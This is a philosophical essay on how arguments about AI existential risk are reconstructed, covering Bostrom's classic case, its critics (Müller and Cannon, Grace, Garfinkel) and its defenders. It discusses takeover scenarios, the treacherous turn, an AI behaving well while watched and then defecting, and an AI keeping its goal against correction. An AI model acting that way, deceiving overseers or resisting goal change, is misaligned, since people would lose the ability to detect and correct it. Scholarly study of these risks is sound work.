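Some arguments may not be worth strengthening. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call an argument an "iron man" when someone has made it stronger than it really was. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), they accept that doing this is often worthwhile. Arguing against a strong opponent is more likely to reveal the truth, so it can be worth constructing one if none turns up. Teachers also do it to help their students. When a student says that it seems impossible to choose principles of justice without knowing anything about ourselves, a kind professor may restate this as the objection that our social relations make us who we are.

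Their main example of a harmful iron man comes from American politics. In January 2012 the journalist Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, how his party could claim to follow Ronald Reagan in never raising taxes when Reagan had raised them. Stahl was right, but Cantor denied this, and his spokesperson interrupted the interview to say that she had her facts wrong. A blogger, Jim Hoft, then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax had fallen from 70% to 28% under Reagan. This is a much better claim than Cantor's, but Hoft presented it as what Cantor had meant and used it to accuse Stahl of dishonesty. Hoft's improved version of the argument made Stahl's accurate criticism look like a straw man.

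Aikin and Casey think it is a mistake to strengthen an argument if it is unlikely to be relevant or successful, if doing so takes time away from more important issues, if it encourages the speaker to produce more bad arguments, or if it makes earlier critics look as though they had attacked a straw man. The last is the main danger when defenders restate the case for AI catastrophe. If the classic argument depended on a sudden jump in capability, a defender who quietly removes that premise and tells Collier that she missed the point is treating her as Hoft treated Stahl. If the argument never depended on such a jump, the defender is only correcting her.

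*Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016), a later version of their work, uses the difference between good and bad iron men to mark the limits of open-mindedness as a virtue. A writer on The Non Sequitur, a blog about bad arguments, pointed out that an improved version of an argument can also hide what is wrong with the proposal someone is actually making.

An even more generous habit is called "mithrilmanning", after the super-strong metal in Tolkien's novels. It happens when a group cannot work out why a respected person believes something, even after trying to steelman it. Someone remarks that the person does seem really smart, everyone nods, and the conversation moves on. Unlike a steelman, this gives people no argument to examine. The word comes from a member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and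 has taken a strong interest in AI risk. The member saw mithrilmanning quite often in the movement, especially when the respected person was important, and warned that many people could come to believe a claim that none of them understood.

### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon tried to do for the classic argument roughly what Kaas recommended. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, looked for the strongest version they could find in the literature and reduced it to two premises:

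1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity. They thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, which is human abilities but more of them, including the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a goal the agent already has. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between its premises is invalid.

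Müller and Cannon then tried using the same meaning of intelligence in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a far more intelligent being should be able to as well. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Existing chess programs play better than any human but contain no information about the world beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had imagined a chess computer working out that it could win more often by seizing electricity supplies, but such a machine would no longer be thinking only about chess. Müller and Cannon asked why a machine that could consider all this would not also consider whether winning at chess matters.

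Finally, they tried adding premises. One was that any goal is as good as any other, so there is nothing to reflect about. This relativism would save the second premise, but they objected that nobody who makes the argument had openly stated it or justified it. Another was that a machine could see what is right and lack any motivation to do it. They thought this would need a lot of support, and that anyone who assumed it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They said they had found no sound version of the argument, but that they could be wrong and the risk was still worth investigating.

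Müller and Cannon misread Bostrom's orthogonality thesis before any repairs began. The thesis allows for a machine that understands ethics better than any philosopher and still makes paperclips. They took it to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, which is a much stronger claim. They therefore treated moral insight without moral motivation as an alternative to the thesis, when the thesis already covers it.

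They also left out much of Bostrom's argument. Neither of their premises includes the difficulty of specifying human values, and they discuss instrumental convergence only as an example of a machine thinking more broadly than its task requires. But instrumental convergence also includes the tendency to keep one's present goal, which is why Bostrom thought a machine able to reconsider its goal would usually leave it unchanged.

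In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written several books and papers on AI risk, built a reply around this point. He imagined a paperclip-making AI considering whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it normally keeps its goal. One exception is if a more powerful AI threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach, but promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts the new goal. It would then switch because doing so would result in more paperclips.

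Müller and Cannon had illustrated their objection with a list of thoughts that a superintelligent Go-playing system might have. They found it arbitrary to suppose that the system could conclude that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but not that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström answered that intelligence also involves rejecting what is false, so a more intelligent agent finds it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. The claim that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, is also false if "utility" means the number of Go games the system wins.

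This reply works only if there isn't some other standard that would move the system regardless of its goal. Häggström gave the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" to the combination of claims that would provide one:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

If all three are true, a superintelligent AI would drop its paperclip goal, and Häggström admitted that some of his reasoning was circular because it assumed the AI would keep it. But the classic argument survives if any one of them is false. Someone who gave each a 70% chance and treated them as independent would give all three together only about a 34% chance. The argument therefore doesn't require a claim nearly as strong as relativism, and Häggström called Müller and Cannon's version of relativism "a pretty bad straw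 man". He doubts that morality is objective, but he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

Even the Tall Order might not save anyone, because the true morality might favour replacing people with something happier. Müller and Cannon had written that nobody who warns about AI thinks human extinction would be ethically best while feeling sad about it as a human. Häggström pointed to a passage in *Superintelligence* that comes very close to this view, where Bostrom considers letting a machine convert almost all of the accessible universe into pure pleasure while setting aside the Milky Way for people.

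Müller and Cannon found a real gap. The classic argument requires the Tall Order to be false, or at least not certainly true, and their two-premise version omits this premise. Häggström filled the gap while keeping the conclusion very weak. He counted any probability above zero as "existential risk", so the conclusion holds as long as there is some chance that the Tall Order is false. His own estimate, around 10% over the next hundred years, rests on reasons he gave elsewhere.

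Cannon also put the paper to the people it discusses, posting a summary in the LessWrong forum thread *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* (2021) and asking readers to find mistakes. One objected to the words "would be out of human control", because most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* be. The reply from the paper's side was that they had meant "definitely", but that perhaps the argument didn't require this and had "a different shape". Another reader, a moral realist, readily accepted the orthogonality thesis, since a machine could know that making paperclips is wrong and make them anyway. A third thought that much of the reason to worry came from the claim that human values are fragile, which the reconstruction leaves out.

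Not all of the replies were good. One reader cited AIXI-tl, a mathematically defined agent that would need too much computation to build, as proof that a superintelligence can have a stable goal. Someone else pointed out that AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all, so we can learn nothing from it about agents that can. Müller and Cannon had made a similar point in the paper.

They consulted defenders before publishing, and in their acknowledgements they thank both Häggström and Stuart Armstrong, who has defended a version of the orthogonality thesis, for comments on drafts. Häggström's reply even accepts that the two-premise version captures an important aspect of how many researchers think. A reconstruction can therefore satisfy one defender and strike another as plainly wrong, which makes an Ideological Turing Test hard to run on an argument that many people share.

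### Grace's basic case

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, criticised an argument of just this kind. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, drew its outline from "countless conversations" among people concerned about AI risk, and from various reading:

1. Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed.
2. If they are, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, from a human point of view, as an empty universe.
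3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will take control of it either rapidly or gradually.

This argument takes material from both Bostrom and Yudkowsky but is not the argument either of them made. The first step rests partly on the possibility that machine learning will produce goal-directed systems by accident, and the third allows for a gradual loss of control as well as a sudden one. That makes the basic case harder to refute than a version with only one route to disaster. But few people are likely to hold every part of it for the reasons Grace lists, and any author can disown the part she refutes.

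Aikin and Casey would ask whether this is a "hollow man", their name for a position that someone invents, assigns to a vague group of opponents and then refutes. They object to hollow men when people use them to end a discussion or to make the other side look incompetent. Grace did neither. She listed gaps in the reasoning, said some could probably be filled, and concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she didn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

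Her first objection resembles Müller and Cannon's, but concerns the word "goal-directed". Businesses have reason to want systems that pursue an objective without constant instructions. The second step requires a stronger kind of goal-directedness, close to always doing whatever scores highest on a single ranking of outcomes, because that would give a system a reason to take control of everything. A system could be good at making Walmart profitable without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. To fill this gap, a defender has to show that the pressures towards the first kind of system also lead to the second, or that the first kind is dangerous enough.

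Grace also described what the world might look like if each gap turned out to matter, which makes her objections easier to check against events. In one description, most demand is for systems like the early GPT models, which transform inputs without trying to achieve anything. Developers have since put enormous effort into building agents, so this description no longer fits well. However, an agent that completes software projects need not maximise anything.

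Combining arguments from different periods let Grace notice a premise that may no longer apply. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile, because a future designed by something with all our values except our dislike of boredom could be almost worthless. Grace replied that a human face is fragile in the same sense, since it looks wrong without a nose, but AI systems trained on pictures of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. Forgetting a whole component is the kind of mistake people make when they write a list from memory. Someone who still relies on the fragility argument needs to show that the smaller errors of a trained system would also be disastrous, or that training could produce a system that only pretends to share our values, a possibility Grace acknowledged.

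Grace's last objection applied the whole argument to corporations instead of AI. Corporations pursue goals, those goals don't match human goals very well, and they can do things far beyond the ability of any individual. The same reasoning suggests that corporations will destroy the world, which hardly anyone believes. A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, or are not intelligent or coherent enough, but then the argument about AI should include a premise that says so, which Grace left the defender to supply.

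### Three sceptical arguments with premises added

Sceptics have had less of this attention, because most of their arguments appear in interviews and opinion pieces. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated three of these arguments with numbered premises and evaluated them. They wrote that they were "less concerned with exegetic accuracy", and they attributed no premise to any particular critic. Readers can still ask whether the critics would accept the premises.

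According to the Distraction Argument, talk of existential risk draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues based it on sources including an editorial in Nature and remarks by the researcher Timnit Gebru. Their first premise lists four effects of such talk: more hype and investment, tech executives dominating policy discussions, companies framing public debate around future risks, and politicians writing laws about future AI. Their second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. This conditional only repeats the inference, as in Jacquette's example about roses and violets. The critics would probably accept it but would hardly agree that their case needs all four effects.

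Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the rise in investment, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. They also noted that California's governor had signed bills about deepfakes while vetoing one about catastrophic risk. This is good evidence against a large distraction. But they conceded that there could be *some* distraction, which is all the conclusion means as they worded it.

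The Argument from Human Frailty starts from remarks that the most pressing dangers come from people misusing AI or believing the hype about it, and not from a power-hungry superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues supplied the premise that human frailty is a *necessary* condition of AI posing an existential risk. They also supplied the premise that if we can reduce the risk by reducing frailty, and have other reasons to do so, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of AI takeover. They then gave good reasons to doubt both premises. But calling misuse the more urgent problem does not imply that AI would be harmless without it. Geoffrey Hinton, whom they cite on the danger of misuse, left Google so that he could warn about AI, and he would hardly accept the argument's conclusion.

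The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is closer to its sources. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips until the economy was fully automated. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints, and people could intervene at each one, so people can prevent the catastrophe.

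Sceptics would probably accept all of this, and many of the people they criticise would accept much of it, since a campaign for a pause in AI development assumes that people can still intervene. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people would recognise the danger in time and cooperate. Swoboda and colleagues identified these as implicit assumptions and doubted both, partly because no leading laboratory had joined the six-month pause that campaigners called for in 2023. For the later checkpoints, they replied that a superintelligence could copy itself, manipulate people and get weapons by hacking. Richards and colleagues might answer that this assumes what they dispute, that enough intelligence can make up for a lack of physical infrastructure. Schmidt might not defend the argument at all, because by 2023 he had said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

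### Repairs for and against one's own side

The Ideological Turing Test is useful for reporting what Bostrom or Pinker argued, while Kaas's advice is suited to deciding how much to worry about AI. Aikin and Casey's warning matters most when critics argue in front of an audience, which has limited time and may misunderstand who said what.

Steelmanning has an advantage over other kinds of repair because critics who strengthen an opposing argument make their own task harder, so readers have little reason to suspect them of changing it to reach a convenient verdict. A defender who strengthens the same argument benefits from the change, as Hoft did. That alone doesn't make the new version wrong, and defenders sometimes make concessions that weaken their own case, as Häggström did when he admitted that his reasoning was partly circular.

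A critic's repair has this advantage only if it makes the argument stronger. An added premise can make an argument look complete but also make it easier to reject, as with the premises that Charmides supplied for Chatelet's remark about idiots in government. The claim that AI is dangerous *only* through human frailty has this effect, and so does reading the orthogonality thesis as a denial that intelligence has anything to do with reflecting on goals. Nothing suggests that anyone did this on purpose. But if the people who hold a view would reject the premise a critic added for them, the critic may have made their argument easier to answer.

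## What the classic argument claimed

We can tell whether a critic or a defender has changed the classic argument only if we know what it originally claimed. Readers of *Superintelligence* agree that Bostrom relied on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. They disagree about how much he thought these could prove, whether his argument needs a sudden jump in capability, and how likely he thought catastrophe was.

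### How much depends on a sudden jump

According to *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019), the book's argument focuses on the alignment problem, assumes that superintelligence is likely to arrive through a discontinuous jump, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. Adamczewski thought several steps in the argument would fail without the jump. He did this work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran.

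The step to a decisive strategic advantage is less plausible if AI progress is gradual. To take over the world, an AI has to be far ahead of both people and the next most capable AI, but with gradual progress its rivals will usually be close behind. Gradual progress would also let people solve the alignment problem by trial and error, making their mistakes on systems too weak to do much harm. The treacherous turn is less plausible for a similar reason. As one commenter on Adamczewski's summary explained, people would presumably come across weaker AIs that had bad goals and failed to hide them, or that tried to deceive people and got caught.

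The book supports what Adamczewski says about decisive advantage, except that "discontinuous" is too strong a word. Bostrom used "takeoff" for the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He thought that one project would probably pull ahead in a fast takeoff, that several could keep pace in a slow one, and that either might happen in a moderate one.

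A moderate takeoff can happen without a jump in capability. If the capability of the best systems doubled every month for a year, it would rise smoothly by a factor of about 4,000, and a developer three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a system eight times as capable. No one knows whether that would be enough to take over the world. Sammy Martin, who has written several forum posts about these arguments, distinguished fast progress from discontinuous progress in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* He thought this distinction also answered the claim that the case for AI risk had shifted.

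Bostrom's text fits the claim about the treacherous turn less well. The excerpt's main story of such a turn starts with AI systems that become "gradually more capable" over years and decades. They operate trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. Some cause accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic and a drone firing at civilians. Investigators blame the AIs' judgment, and some people call for better-engineered systems. So people in the story do get warnings, but the warnings look like signs of incompetence, not bad goals.

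Earlier in the same chapter, Bostrom explained why tests would not help. "Behaving nicely while in the box", where people confine and watch the AI, is a sensible strategy for both friendly and unfriendly AIs. If both kinds are certain to pass a test, passing it is no evidence that an AI is friendly.

This applies only to an AI that is clever enough to see why it should behave. Adamczewski's point concerns earlier AIs, which might be just cunning enough to try. So the treacherous turn doesn't require a jump in the way he suggested, but it does require either that nobody catches those earlier AIs or that catching them doesn't help. The commenter who had explained the problem suggested it might not help, because misalignment can be easy to see but hard to fix, and people may keep using a misaligned system that is "aligned enough" while it is still weak.

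### How likely a catastrophe

It is harder to say whether Bostrom concluded that catastrophe is likely. The relevant heading in his book is a question, "Existential catastrophe as the default outcome of an intelligence explosion?", and it concerns only what happens *if* there is an explosion. Gregor Betz's 2017 map of the book's arguments, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, keeps this condition and calls the explosion itself "a serious possibility". The map has no separate premise about a jump. However, one of its premises is that a "seed superintelligence" would have the means to bring any resources on Earth, including people, under its control, which assumes a very large lead.

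Someone who doubts that there will be an explosion can still accept a conclusion of this kind and act on it. Another commenter on Adamczewski's summary had the impression that many people who were moved by the argument gave a discontinuity less than a 50% chance, perhaps much less, and thought it worth preparing for anyway. If, for illustration, the chance of an explosion were 10% and catastrophe followed in 60% of those cases, the chance of catastrophe by this route would be 6%. That is unlikely, but it would justify a great deal of effort.

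The commenter thought these people might well turn to other problems if a jump came to look even less likely, and so didn't think they were betting on a tiny probability just because the stakes were enormous. Their position is also compatible with AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which rated the arguments for a jump "uncompelling, but not decisively so". It started from the premise that a single advance rarely brings a technology more than about ten years' worth of ordinary progress.

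However, the commenter admitted not knowing how many people think this way, and what persuaded readers is a separate question from what Bostrom claimed. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, so Adamczewski had some reason to combine that view with the conditional claim and infer a likely catastrophe. But a reader could also draw a much weaker conclusion from the book. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal Futures, thought that people often mischaracterised it, and took its key point to be that research on safety was already worthwhile. A modest chance of disaster is enough to support that point, but far too low to support the "(very likely) doom" that appeared in Quillette nine years later.

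### Garfinkel's criticisms and Elverlin's reply

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with another researcher from Bostrom's institute. Garfinkel took AI risk seriously but thought the classic arguments for it had large gaps.

One of Garfinkel's targets was the "brain in a box" scenario, in which the world has only fairly limited AI until a single system suddenly appears with something like the full range of human abilities. He found it more plausible that abilities would improve fairly smoothly across many systems, so that people would see problems early and have time to work on them. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates two hypotheses that people tend to conflate, though either could be true without the other. "Sudden emergence" is the abrupt arrival of artificial general intelligence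 (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. "Explosive aftermath" is a sudden transformation after AGI arrives.

Garfinkel also objected to inferring what people will build from what they could build. Almost every way of arranging the windows of an airplane leaves at least one of them open. If a plane has 100 windows and each is either open or shut, there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, and only one has every window shut. Nobody concludes that passengers will probably be sucked out, because engineers don't choose arrangements at random. Counting an AI's possible goals is no more informative, unless a defender can also show that developers don't know how to shut the windows. (He had a further complaint, that the arguments treat an AI's goals and its abilities as separate products, which matters mostly for systems trained by deep learning.)

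Søren Elverlin responded to the Garfinkel interview with 80 minutes of video for the AISafety.com Reading Group. His main complaint, in a summary he called incomplete, was that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in "The AI Foom Debate", an exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would take off. Elverlin also disliked the interview format because he couldn't always tell how a spoken sentence was qualified, and listeners could seldom look up a specific passage. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, pointed out that the show notes linked to written versions of some of the arguments. Elverlin replied that he had seen these and dismissed them early on, which might have been a mistake.

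The text mostly supports Elverlin on the brain in a box. Bostrom's takeoff starts at about human level, so his arguments about its speed concern what Garfinkel called the explosive aftermath. The driverless trucks and military drones show that he could also imagine decades of useful, widespread AI before anything dramatic happened. Evidence against sudden emergence therefore weakens the book's case less than a listener might suppose. It still weakens it somewhat, because a newcomer would find it harder to take over a world already full of capable AI systems.

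Garfinkel's airplane-window objection applies only partly to Bostrom. When Bostrom drew his premises together in the chapter on doom, he wrote that the first superintelligence "could easily have non-anthropomorphic final goals", meaning goals unlike a human being's. He argued this from the fact that simple goals are easier to build in, rather than from the number of possible goals. That is a claim about engineering and so the right kind of claim, though he gave little evidence for it. He then considered the objection that programmers would simply give the AI benevolent goals, which he wouldn't have needed to do if he had thought that orthogonality and instrumental convergence settled the matter. But "could easily" is much weaker than "probably will", and a reader who wants to conclude that catastrophe is likely might be tempted to get there by counting possible goals, the inference that Garfinkel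 attacked.

Garfinkel later made the criticism more precise. He thought that the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, as people usually state them, were "not nearly sufficient to establish a high level of risk", but he didn't think they were false. Many presentations had seemed to treat them as nearly sufficient, and he allowed that he might not have stressed this enough in the interview. He treated the discontinuity assumption differently. Yudkowsky and Hanson had both started from the view that economic growth would become much faster, and argued over how sudden, extreme and localised the change would be. If growth is unlikely to speed up in that way, Garfinkel wrote, then the classic arguments also have a mistaken premise.

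This clarification removes much of the conflict with Elverlin, since other people could have drawn the inference from Bostrom's book even if he didn't. But it can be hard to establish that they did. One forum commenter cited Yudkowsky's four statements to Caplan as an example, complaining that they show only that AI won't *necessarily* be aligned, not how hard it would be to align. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had immediately gone on to mention "further reasons why the above problem might be difficult to solve", in a sentence the first commenter hadn't seen.

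### The intuitive core

Martin thought Garfinkel was too hard on the old arguments, each of which he saw as a correct abstract argument that people had applied too literally. For example, he thought there were good general reasons to expect that sufficiently capable AI will eventually lead to very fast progress, but that people had wrongly assumed this had to happen suddenly and in one particular system. He described the classic argument as a vague philosophical picture that people filled in over the following ten years, much as a new scientific field develops, and said the only real error was to mistake the picture for the whole argument. He asked Garfinkel whether the old arguments had a correct "intuitive core".

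Garfinkel thought there was something to the idea. His version of the core was roughly that if we create AI systems more powerful than we are, and their goals diverge from ours, the result would be bad because we couldn't stop them, and it might be hard to make sure that there were no subtle but extremely important divergences. He found the same core in "What Failure Looks Like", an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that doesn't necessarily rely on a sudden jump. He wasn't sure that anyone could turn it into a rigorous argument, and expected to go on feeling its pull even if the newer arguments turned out to have major problems too. (In the interview he had compared this with thinking that the gap in a mathematical proof might yet be filled.)

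Bostrom would surely have accepted this core in 2014, so it faithfully reports something he believed. But it isn't the argument he made, since a person can consistently accept the core and reject the argument, as Garfinkel more or less did. Bostrom gave reasons to think that one system could get far ahead, that it could easily have inhuman goals, and that people would find out too late. The core leaves out those reasons and keeps only a conditional that hardly anyone disputes and a claim qualified by "might".

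Gradual progress in AI, with several developers at similar levels and many small failures along the way, would seriously weaken Bostrom's argument and hardly affect the core. That makes the core safer to believe, but it also means the core's survival is very little evidence of whether the classic argument was any good.

Garfinkel mentioned an even looser alternative, which holds that AI already has safety problems, that the potential harm should grow as systems gain much more power and responsibility, and that the worst failures may turn out to be very hard to avoid. Someone in the 1920s could have said much the same about passenger planes. Planes became bigger and each crash could kill more people, but engineers also made crashes far rarer. This argument is a good reason to pay attention to a technology, but it can't establish whether serious AI failures will also become rarer, which is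 what Bostrom was trying to work out.

Martin believed that any argument about AI risk needed orthogonality, instrumental convergence and eventual fast progress, even if it needed other premises too. He seems right about the weakest form of orthogonality, because if great intelligence guaranteed good goals, highly intelligent AI would not have dangerous ones. Fast progress looks less essential, because people could lose control to more powerful systems over a century. Garfinkel also noted that economists have not settled whether growth will eventually become much faster.

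Bostrom wasn't vague about speed either. He described three kinds of takeoff with rough durations, and devoted a whole chapter to whether the frontrunner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Later versions of the argument that don't depend on a leading system leave this material out, so they can hardly have filled in its details. Martin's history is more accurate for orthogonality and instrumental convergence, where people kept the old claims and looked for the extra premises needed to draw conclusions about real systems.

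### The dispute over "strong orthogonality"

Even the orthogonality thesis, which nearly everyone in these exchanges accepted, has come to mean different things to different people. In April 2026 a writer using the name lumpenspace published *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that set off a long argument about who believed the claim it attacked. At least four claims were in play:

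- An AI with almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible.
- For someone who understands intelligence well enough to design a mind from scratch, building one that pursues a strange goal is no harder than the goal itself makes it.
- Among the AIs that people actually build, intelligence and goals have no relationship, or hardly any.
- An AI that reflects on itself and keeps improving itself should be expected to keep whatever crude goal it picked up in training.

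Bostrom's thesis was the possibility claim. Yudkowsky has called this the weak form, and the claim about designing a mind the strong form. Lumpenspace accepted the possibility claim but argued against the last claim. Lumpenspace's argument is that an AI that wants only paperclips has to preserve the idea of a paperclip through every revolution in its understanding of physics, which takes effort. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake don't have that burden, so they should tend to win a long competition.

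One critic couldn't see where lumpenspace had found the opposing view. The critic read both of Yudkowsky's forms as claims about what a designer could do in a universe without competitors, and called it "trivially false" that competition would produce every goal equally often. The critic was unsure even of the strong form, citing an AI that must cover the universe in paperclips while believing that 4 is a prime number. That goal is simple to describe, but building a competent mind around it might be very awkward.

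Lumpenspace replied that the strong thesis says intelligence and goals are orthogonal, and quoted a small poll as evidence that people read it that way. The poll came from an earlier post on an effective altruism forum. Its writer had met several people who answered doubts about the level of AI risk by repeating Bostrom's remark that intelligence and motivation are like orthogonal axes on a graph. When the writer asked readers what the thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and final goals, 14 of 16 chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship".

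These numbers are weak evidence of a widespread misreading. Someone objected that respondents might have taken "no relationship" to mean only that intelligence doesn't logically imply any particular goal, which is close to what Bostrom meant. When the writer ran a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 people chose answers about theoretical possibility, but an early comment had called the other reading clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. The writer estimated that between 20% and 80% of the movement's members who knew the thesis misread it.

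Still, the misreading is easy to make, and Bostrom's image of the axes encourages it, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Even *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a careful reconstruction, describes cognitive abilities as "largely independent" of final goals, which a reader could take either way. The claim Lumpenspace opposes also changed. The essay opposes the claim that an AI *should be expected* to keep a crude goal, but as another reader noticed, a note added later opposes the claim that it *can* keep one.

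Bostrom expected a superintelligence to keep its goal because doing so is an instrumentally convergent aim, which the book discusses under the heading "Goal-content integrity". He didn't derive this from orthogonality, so lumpenspace's essay is more relevant to instrumental convergence than to the thesis in its title. The essay is also weakest, as lumpenspace came close to admitting, if one AI gets so far ahead that it has no rivals left, which is the situation that most worried Bostrom. Lumpenspace didn't promise that people would survive the winning AI. If the essay is right, that AI will value intelligence above everything else, which gives it as much use for people's resources as a paperclip maker would have.

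## Restating the argument for deep learning, premise by premise

Garfinkel had also said in the interview that it was unclear how thought experiments such as the paperclip maker relate to modern machine learning. In 2020 a forum user named Ofer replied that the two were easy to connect. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), engineers train a neural network by rewarding its actions. Ofer thought a system trained to maximise reward was exactly the kind of "agent" that Bostrom's book is about, and suggested replacing the word "agent" with "deep RL agent" throughout the classic arguments to see whether any of them became false.

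Ofer restated the instrumental convergence thesis for deep reinforcement learning (RL). In the new version, resources, self-preservation and so on would help a deep RL agent achieve any of a wide range of goals, so many intelligent deep RL agents will probably pursue them. Garfinkel agreed that the thesis is abstract enough to transfer easily, but he still didn't think it was enough to show much risk by itself. He also thought that two parts of the classic argument fit badly with how engineers are likely to build AI: the focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly makes better AI, and the thought experiments about a machine that obeys a command literally and single-mindedly.

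Ofer's test is easier to pass than it looks. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents that have goals and are good at pursuing them, so it would hold whatever the agents were made of. The substitution cannot show whether deep RL produces agents with dangerous goals, which is the question most later work on the argument has addressed.

### The news feed

Ofer made the question concrete with an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the algorithm that chooses posts for a Facebook user's news feed. Neither Ofer nor Garfinkel knew how the real algorithm worked, so they supposed that it used deep RL with a reward something like user engagement. Ofer asked whether instrumental convergence would apply to it at a large enough scale.

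Garfinkel imagined an algorithm that orders friends' recent posts and gets a reward for the length of the browsing session. He thought more training might make it addictive or politically polarising, but he would have been surprised if it developed long-run objectives in any meaningful sense, because sessions are short.

Engineers usually control how much the future counts in training with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. The training procedure tries to increase the discounted return:

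G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. A reward 50 steps away keeps γ⁵⁰ of its weight, which is about 0.5% if γ is 0.9 and about 95% if γ is 0.999. Garfinkel's imaginary feed is more short-sighted than with either value of γ, because it gives no weight to anything that happens after the session.

Ofer replied that Facebook wouldn't want such a short-sighted feed. Suppose the algorithm shows someone a horrible post by a troll. The user spends hours arguing with the troll, decides that Facebook is awful, and stays away for months. To use made-up numbers, suppose each step is a day, the argument adds five hours today, and the user then misses 90 days at an hour a day. If γ is 0.8, the missed hours have a discounted value of about 4, so training favours showing the post. If γ is 0.99, the value is about 59, and training favours hiding it. Ofer pointed out that an hour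 of someone's time today isn't worth 100 times as much to Facebook as an hour next month. A daily γ of 0.86 would imply roughly that ratio.

So the substitution also needs the premise that developers will train AI on rewards that reach far into the future, or that AI will acquire long-term goals in some other way. Ofer expects such training because companies have long-term interests, which someone could believe without having any view about catastrophe. But a long horizon doesn't imply harmful behaviour, and in the troll example it makes the feed behave better.

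The two also disagreed about what the feed could learn to do. Garfinkel argued that it would have to try an enormous number of very strange actions before finding a precise way to manipulate the outside world, and that most such strategies would be terrible at earning reward. If it did start using such strategies, he expected someone to notice long before it killed anyone to stop a session from ending. Ofer answered that training makes a system better at prediction and planning, because these bring more reward, and that a sufficiently intelligent system would hide what it was doing, as in the treacherous turn. Ofer didn't think anyone could be very confident that it would give itself away first.

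### Reward and goals

The substitution has a deeper problem. Ofer described deep RL as training an agent to maximise its reward, which makes it sound as though the agent wants reward. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected to this step in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In training, reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. The network can earn a lot of reward without wanting it, or even having a concept of it.

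In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives an example of how this can happen. Suppose engineers reward a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system might learn to look for green arrows. If the engineers then move the arrow away from the exit, the system will go to the arrow instead. The reward was right, so this is a failure of inner alignment, as with the system that kept collecting shields.

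Similarly, a discount factor (γ) of 0.999 determines how much later rewards count in training, but not how far ahead the trained system plans. The system might learn good habits that involve no planning, or it might train on short tasks and still acquire a goal that extends much further into the future.

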